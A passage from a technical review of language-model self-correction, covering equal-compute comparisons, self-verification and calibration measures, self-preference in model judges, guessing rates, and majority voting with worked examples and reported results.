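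### Giving the alternative the same computation

A comparison with other methods has to account for compute. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, points out that an improvement over a single chain of thought would therefore not show that criticism helped. A majority vote over seven independent attempts might have improved the score more.

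Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated, including critiques and discarded attempts. The vote can use any number of samples, so its accuracy can be plotted against the number of tokens used. Mirzaei drew 16 answers to each question, repeatedly took smaller groups from that pool, and recorded how often each group's majority was right and how many tokens it had used. Mirzaei then interpolated between group sizes to find the vote's accuracy at the same token count as the method under test.

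The experiment covered Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The figures for Self-Refine, in per cent, were:

| Model and benchmark | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Vote at the same token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
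| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine made no difference in five of the six settings compared with a single chain of thought, yet it used roughly five to six times as many tokens. A vote using the same number of tokens would have scored 3.6 to 6.3 points higher. Without the comparison in the last column, the experiment would not have shown this loss.

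In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, Mirzaei found no case where a method was reliably better than voting with equal compute, and ten where it was reliably worse. With 150 questions, the experiment could typically detect only differences of about five or six points or more. Three of the six Self-Refine results remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The models were also small, so the findings may not apply to the strongest current ones.

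Counting only generated tokens, if anything, favored revision. To write a critique, the model has to reread the question and the earlier answer, whereas a fresh sample needs only the question. When Mirzaei also counted the tokens read by one method, which asks the model to choose among eight solutions, its deficit to the vote on GSM8K grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the smallest model.

Some forms of revision do pass an equal-compute test. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this method scored 90.0% and used about 80% fewer tokens than a vote among 20 samples, which scored 90.6%. On a harder set, with a different model, it beat the vote by 11.7 points with nearly the same compute. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), ordinary self-refinement produced only small gains for the extra tokens, mainly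 in models of middling ability. The result of an equal-compute test therefore depends a good deal on how the procedure decides when to revise.

### When the procedure decides the result

Software problems can undermine even a well-designed comparison. Zhang had matching records for two of the GSM8K runs, and checking them answer by answer showed that the accuracy figures for both were misleading.

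OLMo-3-7B, an open model, got the same 533 problems right before and after revision. In this run, the model acted as a verifier that could keep or change the previous answer. It output an explicit decision to keep the answer in 869 cases. In another 432, about a third of the total, the program kept the answer by default, so the stable score was partly a result of that rule and not only of the model's decisions.

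The choice of rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy after revision was 37.1% when Zhang's program applied the keep-or-change rule, and 0.0% when it marked the model's proposed answers directly. Zhang treats this as a fault of format and scoring, and neither number should be read as a measure of how well the model reasons.

The other run involved Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft. It corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, for a net loss of 4. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, since the standard deviation for 58 changes is about $\sqrt{58}$, or 7.6 answers. A more basic problem was that the software stopped the model's reasoning after 1,024 tokens and then asked for a final answer. This limit cut off 650 of the first attempts and 546 of the revisions.

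So nearly half of the first answers came from incomplete reasoning. A second pass might have corrected some of them by continuing the work, or made others wrong because the limit interrupted a check. The counts are accurate for this truncated procedure, but we cannot infer from them how revision affects a reasoning model that is allowed to finish.

Mirzaei found a less obvious failure in Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer to be wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged all its answers correct on both benchmarks, so it never retried. Reflexion still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for sampling with the same compute. The difference was within the range of chance and could not have come from reflection. Mirzaei noticed the problem because the records included how often the model retried. Testing reflection itself required a second version that forced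 retries.

### A checklist for reading a claim

Kamoi and colleagues offer a checklist for researchers designing these experiments. The version below is for people reading the results, and it adds questions about transitions, cost and software.

- Does the claim concern the model's own abilities, the value of external information, or superiority over other methods? The comparison should match.
- Did the correct answers influence when or how the model revised?
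- Is the starting accuracy close to what the same model scores elsewhere with a good prompt?
- Do the researchers report both recovery and harm? If so, a reader can work out the break-even point and compare it with the accuracy of the model they intend to use.
- Did the alternative method receive as many tokens, including those that the revision spent on critiques and failed attempts?
- Is the net change large compared with the number of answers that changed?
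- How often did the revision run, finish, and return an answer that the program could read?
- If the result is negative, did the researchers try a strong correction prompt? A poor one can make self-correction look worse than it is, just as a poor first prompt can make it look better.

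## Asking the model to judge its own answer

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model should be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers usually test this without asking the model to revise its answers. They collect the answers, ask the model to judge each one, and compare its judgements with the answer key.

### Five ways to obtain a judgement

The simplest method is to ask the model to write whether its answer is correct, for example whether 18 dollars is the right answer to Christina's gift-bag problem. Another is to ask it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, and models heavily favor round numbers.

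In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) took the judgement from the token probabilities instead. Their prompt gives a question, a proposed answer, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They record the probability that the model assigns to (A), which they call P(True), rather than sampling a letter. This can distinguish between two answers that would both get the verdict "true" but might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. The method requires access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their leading models.

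Another way to judge an answer is to sample several and check whether they agree, without asking the model to evaluate any of them. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, applies this idea to longer texts. The model writes a passage, such as a short biography, and then writes it several more times from the same prompt. Software checks each sentence of the original against the new versions. If the original gives a birth year of 1931 and the others give 1928, 1940 and 1935, the model probably made the year up. The method needs only the model's text output, but each extra version costs money, and the method misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

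The last way is to train a probe on the network's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the activity carries information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when asked to judge the answer.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | Text only | One call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One call, or none if the model states it with the answer |
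| P(True) | Token probabilities | One call that generates a single token |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several further answers |
| Probe | Internal activity, plus marked answers for training | Very little after training |

When researchers ask a model to judge its own answer, they include the answer in the prompt as ordinary text. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model normally has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else wrote.

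### Calibration and separation

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers, of which four are right, and 60% in the other five, of which two are right. (All these numbers are invented.)

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The usual version sorts $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

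$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here accuracy is 80% in the 90% group and 40% in the 60% group, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The result depends on the grouping. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while others use ten confidence ranges of equal width, so figures from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

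The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that gives 50% every time scores 0.25, so this one did only slightly better.

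For self-correction, it matters most whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and neither measure shows this directly. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The example has 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

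Two more invented models, each with the same six right answers out of ten, show how far the measures can disagree:

| Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% for right answers, 85% for wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't indicate which four answers to revise. The model that states 95% or 85% is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but a program could catch all its mistakes by flagging everything below 90%. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Given enough marked answers, one can learn that "85%" from this model means "wrong" and convert the numbers accordingly, but rescaling can't separate answers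 that all have the same score.

### The early case for self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. These were text predictors without chat training, far weaker than today's models. Each model answered trivia questions, solved arithmetic and GSM8K problems, completed programming tasks, and filled in the missing last word of passages. It then judged its own answers by P(True).

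Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

That success depended on the prompt. With no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding twenty examples of judged answers improved calibration considerably, but improved separation less. The examples came from the same test sets and showed the correct verdicts, so this evaluation was not purely intrinsic. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers and less on code and GSM8K, where answers are long.

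Models of every size also classified answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. One possible reason is that a model's own mistakes tend to be close to the limit of what it can detect.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested whether a model could predict, before answering, that it would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and calculated the share that were correct. They then added a new output to the network and trained the whole model to predict this share, which they called P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. On tasks outside its training, its AUROC was sometimes much lower, at 0.624 for GSM8K and 0.606 for the missing-word task.

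P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimated probability of knowing the answer was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

But a model could do well at this by recognising hard questions, without any information about its own knowledge. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had been trained on different data. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was about 0.06 higher on the questions that only it answered correctly, so each had some information about its own knowledge, but the size of the gap suggests that much of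 the prediction came from general difficulty.

### Choosing among its own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a harder test. A model answered each question several times to create a pool of answers. Its generation score was the accuracy of an answer picked at random from the pool. Its discrimination score was the accuracy of the answer it judged best after reading the whole pool. Because both scores use the same pool, the difference between them shows whether the model chooses better than a random draw.

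Having models choose among their own answers produced no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 experiments. The experiments covered models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and tasks in mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. The smallest Llama 2 model did much worse when it chose, falling from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. The largest Llama 2 model produced one of the two significant gains, rising from 53.2% to 56.4% on the same task. Adding examples or a chain of thought to the prompt made no real difference.

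The design limits how large a gain could be. When the answers in the pool are all right or all wrong, even a perfect judge can't beat a random draw. If only a tenth of the questions have mixed pools, and half the answers in those pools are right, perfect judgement adds five points. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that the ability is absent. Still, the design can't easily explain a loss of 17 points, and even the significant gains were small.

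These results need not contradict the earlier ones. Kadavath and colleagues pooled answers to many different questions, so a model could separate right answers from wrong ones partly by detecting which questions were easy. Jiang and colleagues had the model choose between answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty couldn't help. A model may be able to detect that a problem is hard without being able to pick out the correct solution. That ability could help it decide where to spend more effort, but not which answer to keep.

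### False approvals and false rejections

Planning problems and puzzles allow a sharper test because a simple program can check any solution exactly. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, in which a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks by legal moves. GPT-4 wrote a plan, judged it in response to a separate prompt, and tried again if it found fault, until it approved a plan or reached 15 rounds.

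Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid, and GPT-4 approved 54 of those. It also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. So 59% of the plans it approved were valid (54 of 92), hardly better than the 55% for all final plans.

The 84% false approval rate, however, probably overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an arbitrary invalid plan, because it counts only final plans. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so nearly every final plan was an approved one. When GPT-4 spotted an invalid plan, it usually wrote another, and the rejected plan was not counted. The rate does describe what a user of this loop would receive.

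Later tests on fixed sets of solutions avoid that problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, report these errors for GPT-4:

| Task | Wrong solutions approved | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) |
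| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 judged proposed solutions reasonably well, as it did ordinary Blocksworld plans, but its verdicts didn't always match its own calculations. Given expressions that equal 24, it computed the value correctly for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct.

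When the actions and objects in Blocksworld were given arbitrary labels, GPT-4 rejected almost every plan. Its verdicts were right 79.6% of the time, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge when most of the solutions are wrong.

GPT-4 erred in the same direction on graph colouring. The task is to colour the points of a network, using as few colours as possible, so that no two linked points match. Checking a colouring mostly means looking at each link in turn. Yet GPT-4 approved only 5 of 118 right colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (6.5%), so it was, if anything, slightly more likely to approve a wrong colouring than a right one.

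Rejecting correct answers was enough to make revision harmful in an earlier experiment, reported in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 graphs correctly on the first attempt, but only one after judging and revising its own colourings. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the runs but didn't recognise any of them as correct. In 39 of those runs, it objected to links that weren't in the graph.

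These experiments weaken the argument that models should find checking easy because it takes fewer steps. A short procedure helps only if the model follows it reliably, and the GPT-4 of 2023 often invented the facts it was meant to check. Reasoning models can go through the links one by one before giving a verdict, so the error rates may be a poor guide to how current systems perform.

### Does a model favour its own text?

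Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that leading models could recognise their own text and preferred it. The better a model was at recognising its text, the stronger its preference, and further training increased both recognition and preference.

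A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers test for bias by counting how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is the worse of two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this test. A judge that got a question wrong probably doesn't know the right answer, so it may pick the worse answer even when another model wrote both.

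To correct for this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model and asked again. On a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of being the better one, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. On a reading comprehension test, Llama's preference for its own worse answers disappeared. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance under this comparison.

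Self-preference is therefore smaller than early work suggested, but not zero. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tested judges that choose between two answers, whereas in self-correction a model usually judges one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models judging single answers to questions about medical images. Among wrong answers, all six models accepted their own more often than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

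A model could also approve its own wrong answers without favouring them, because the error that produced an answer can recur in the check. If a model treats absent guests as grounds for a second discount, it will make that mistake when solving Christina's problem and overlook it when checking, even if it can't tell whose answer it is reading. For self-correction, the cause matters less than the possibility that a model is worst at catching its own mistakes.

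### Stated confidence in newer models

Recent tests mostly rely on stated confidence, because it works with any model. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. It may arise because confidence follows difficulty only loosely, which would make it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

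One of the six sets had known probabilities. The model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from official US life tables. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models guessed about equally well, with true chances of 54.2% and 52.8%. But the reasoning models stated 53.5% on average and the chat models 66.5%, so the reasoning models were much better at judging their answers, at least in this task. On the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, the 11 models together still stated 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%.

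ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. The questions included spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Anyone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%.

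These Brier scores partly reflect how many questions each model got right, so they don't measure self-knowledge alone. Performance also varied with the type of question. The better models were, if anything, underconfident about the unknowable facts, perhaps because those questions are so plainly unanswerable, whereas a logic puzzle that a model has misread has no such obvious sign that the answer may be wrong.

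The most demanding test of a recent model asked it to forecast its success rather than judge finished answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

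The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. Its estimates still carried information, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking result is rather uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of which shared a method, but the overconfidence is clear. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

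A model's account of what it knows can also change with the wording of the question. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When asked whether it knew the answer to the same question, it claimed not to. In another example, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer when asked whether it knew.

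### How often models guess

A model also judges itself, in effect, when it chooses between answering a question and responding that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, created the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure this choice on factual questions. The benchmark penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. Most tests count only right answers, so a guess can gain points but never lose any.

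The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it is

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{declined questions}}$$

or how often the model answered anyway, among the questions it did not get right. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, its rate was 88%, far above the 48% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

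Leading models differ in how readily they guess, and this can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed at a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. This suggests that OpenAI changed when the model declines to answer more than it changed what the model knows.

The rate is much less informative about self-knowledge. A model that declines every question gets 0%, the best possible score, without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

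A high rate can also come from good judgement. A model might be 80% confident in each of 100 answers, and rightly so. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer every question. It will get 80 right and 20 wrong and decline none, for a guessing rate of 100%. The formula leaves out the 80 right answers and counts the 20 wrong ones as poor judgement, even though answering was reasonable.

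Measuring self-knowledge would require making the model answer the questions it declined. If those forced answers were wrong far more often than its other answers, the model was declining the right questions, whereas about equal accuracy would mean it was merely cautious.

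## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

Majority voting uses several answers from a model without asking the model to judge any of them. If most samples for the question about Christina's party give 24 dollars, a program can return 24 even if the model could not pick 24 over 18 when shown both.

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency using prompts with a few worked examples, and a program extracted each final answer from the text after "The answer is". In the standard version, each answer counts as one vote, but a program can also weight the votes differently.

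In one example, the model has to find the distance between two stops Henry makes on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM always took the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 to get the correct answer, 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

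### The original results

In 2022, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses per question from four models and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the vote with a single response made of the likeliest tokens. On GSM8K the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Single response | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 |
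| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion, later version) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

These gains are now mostly of historical interest, since a small open model from 2024 gets about 85% on the same problems in one attempt, but the controls are still informative. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 ways and took a vote among the resulting answers, which scored only 19.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the reasoning rather than the prompt. Returning the sample to which the model gave the highest probability also helped less than voting, which is evidence against the idea that a model's own probabilities are a good guide to its best answer.

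### What independent votes can do

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote among five samples is right when at least three are:

$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

At $p = 0.6$ the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so five votes raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%. At $p = 0.4$ five votes lower it from 40% to about 32%. With 41 votes the figures are roughly 90% and 10%, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model is already most likely to give.

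Voting doesn't help when a model's individual answers to a yes-or-no question are right exactly half the time. When UL2 had to track whether a coin was heads up after several flips, its accuracy was 50.4% with one response and 50.5% with a vote over 40. It scored zero with either method when asked to join the last letters of four words, because voting can only pick the right answer if at least one response gives it.

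With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, returns the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 32% when there is only one wrong answer. With enough samples, the right answer almost always wins. But if one wrong answer takes 45% and the others share the remaining 15%, a large vote will almost always be wrong, even though the model is right just as often. A large vote is therefore reliable only when the right answer is the model's most common one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) likewise calls the two-answer calculation the pessimistic case for questions with open-ended answers.

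### Why more votes can lower accuracy

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. For any one question they are, because the software draws each response separately. But a model that is right 60% of the time overall usually answers some questions correctly and repeats the same mistake on others. Across a whole test, its samples for the same question therefore tend to be right together or wrong together.

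Take a test with two-answer questions. The model gets half of them right 85% of the time and the other half 45% of the time (invented numbers):

| | One sample | 5 votes | 41 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 85% | 97% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Harder half | 45% | 41% | 26% | 0% |
| Whole test | 65% | 69% | 63% | 50% |

As more answers are sampled, accuracy rises at first because results on the easier questions improve quickly, then falls as the vote on the harder ones slowly settles on the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 and explained it by the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

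Bahuguna examined whether voting hurts accuracy on individual questions. The study tested two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote among 64 samples raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

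Those percentages sound worse than they are because they count every loss equally. If a model gets a question right 3% of the time, a vote will reduce that to zero, and this 3-point loss counts as much as Qwen's largest loss, 47 points. A few questions gained 66 points or more, enough to raise the average. Still, a vote can lower accuracy on a particular hard question.

Statisticians measure shared error by the correlation $\gamma$ between any two votes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

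$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

At a correlation of 0.1, 40 votes are equivalent to about eight independent votes, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten. In the invented test above, the correlation is about 0.18, so no number of votes would be equivalent to more than six independent ones. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, but not whether it settles above 50%. If the chance of a correct vote is at least 50% on every question, correlation only slows the improvement. If the chance is below 50% on some questions, the error rate of a very large vote approaches the proportion of such questions.

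Asking different models doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall must come from giving weaker models an equal vote, not only from shared mistakes.

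### Number of samples, temperature and weights

Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten samples, which captured most of the gain in their experiments. Forty samples require generating about 40 times as many tokens as one, but a service can run them in parallel, so they don't take 40 times as long. Successive rounds of criticism have to run one after another.

Stronger models make fewer errors for extra samples to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. It scored 98% with one response, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which took about 15 times the tokens. Using 15 responses removed four-fifths of the errors, which might justify the extra tokens where mistakes have serious consequences. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts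 from several documents. That gain amounts to one of the 250 questions Loo used.

At a temperature near zero, the samples are almost identical and a vote has little effect, while a high temperature makes each sample less accurate. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7 and found that the exact setting did not matter much. They also compared random sampling with beam search, a method that looks for high-probability responses. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with one beam search response and 19.7% with one random sample. With ten responses and a vote, random sampling reached 25.3% and beam search only 21.2%, because beam search produces responses that resemble one another.

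Wang and colleagues found that giving more weight to PaLM's confident answers did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. Weighting responses by their probabilities, adjusted for length, scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. PaLM had assigned nearly the same adjusted probability to all its responses, right or wrong.

Newer signals have done little better. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of cases.

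Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B ends its reasoning by naming an option, and Bahuguna recorded how much more probable that letter was than the next-best one. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the typical odds were more than 700 million to one. The reasoning has apparently determined the answer by the time the model names a letter, so the letter's probability reveals little about whether the reasoning was sound. Right answers had somewhat wider margins when Bahuguna pooled all the questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which are the ones a weighted vote compares. Other signals may work better. Bahuguna notes that every signal in Taubenfeld and colleagues' 2025 work on confidence-weighted voting could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

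### Stopping early, and answers that cannot be counted

A program can stop sampling before it reaches its limit. If the limit is five and the first three answers are all 24, the other two can't change the result. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, stops as soon as the answers seem to have converged. Loo cites reductions of up to 7.9 times in the number of samples, with a loss in accuracy of less than 0.1%.

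Early stopping reduces the number of samples, but it can't prevent a wrong answer from winning the vote. Bahuguna tried a version that drew eight samples, stopped if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise went on to 64. With Qwen, it averaged about 40 samples per question and scored 36.8%, practically the same as the full vote's 36.9%. If six of the first eight samples share a mistake, this version returns the wrong answer without drawing any more.

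Counting identical answers doesn't work for essays, summaries and long explanations because two of them hardly ever match word for word. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to such text if there were a good measure of whether two responses agree. In universal self-consistency, another method from 2023, the model reads all its responses in one prompt and selects the one most consistent with the rest. The procedure then relies on the model's judgement again, but only about which responses agree, not which are true.

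Loo's experiments used a similar step, in which a second model picked the most consistent answer. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite did best with about ten samples and slightly worse beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to occasional faulty reasoning among the extra samples. But when votes are simply counted, a few stray answers rarely outvote a clear majority, so the model that picked the answers may have caused at least part of the decline.

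### Is consistency almost correctness?

Liang and colleagues' "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis offers a general reason to expect that answers which agree will tend to be correct. A model learns from a very large body of text, most of which is correct because its developers try to remove errors. The model stores this knowledge as probabilities, so its answers vary even where the text was definite. Making it more consistent, by voting or otherwise, reinforces the answers it already tends to give, including wrong ones. Since the training text contains more truth than error, the overall effect should be positive.

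They expect the hypothesis to fail on tasks outside what the model learned, such as puzzles absent from its training text or questions that need outside information. They think much of the evidence against self-feedback comes from such tests.

One step in the argument is weak because each vote concerns a single question, and a popular misconception can outnumber the truth on a particular subject even if training text is mostly correct overall. The argument also fits recall better than reasoning. No document states how many gift bags Christina needs, so a model that subtracts the absent guests twice is not repeating something it read. The exception for questions outside a model's training is also hard to use. Unless someone can identify those questions in advance, anyone can explain away a failed vote by saying afterwards that the question was one of them.

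Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME. In all 12 settings, the majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the samples agreed. But the rank correlation, which would be 1 if agreement ordered the questions perfectly, was only between 0.20 and 0.59.

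The most consistent model was not the most accurate. On the same GPQA questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with the majority, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The majority answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and found the same difference in agreement, with equal accuracy for the two models. Some of the agreement may not depend on the content of the answers. Althoubi reports that accuracy in one of Ding's checks fell from 50% to 29% when the answer options were reordered.

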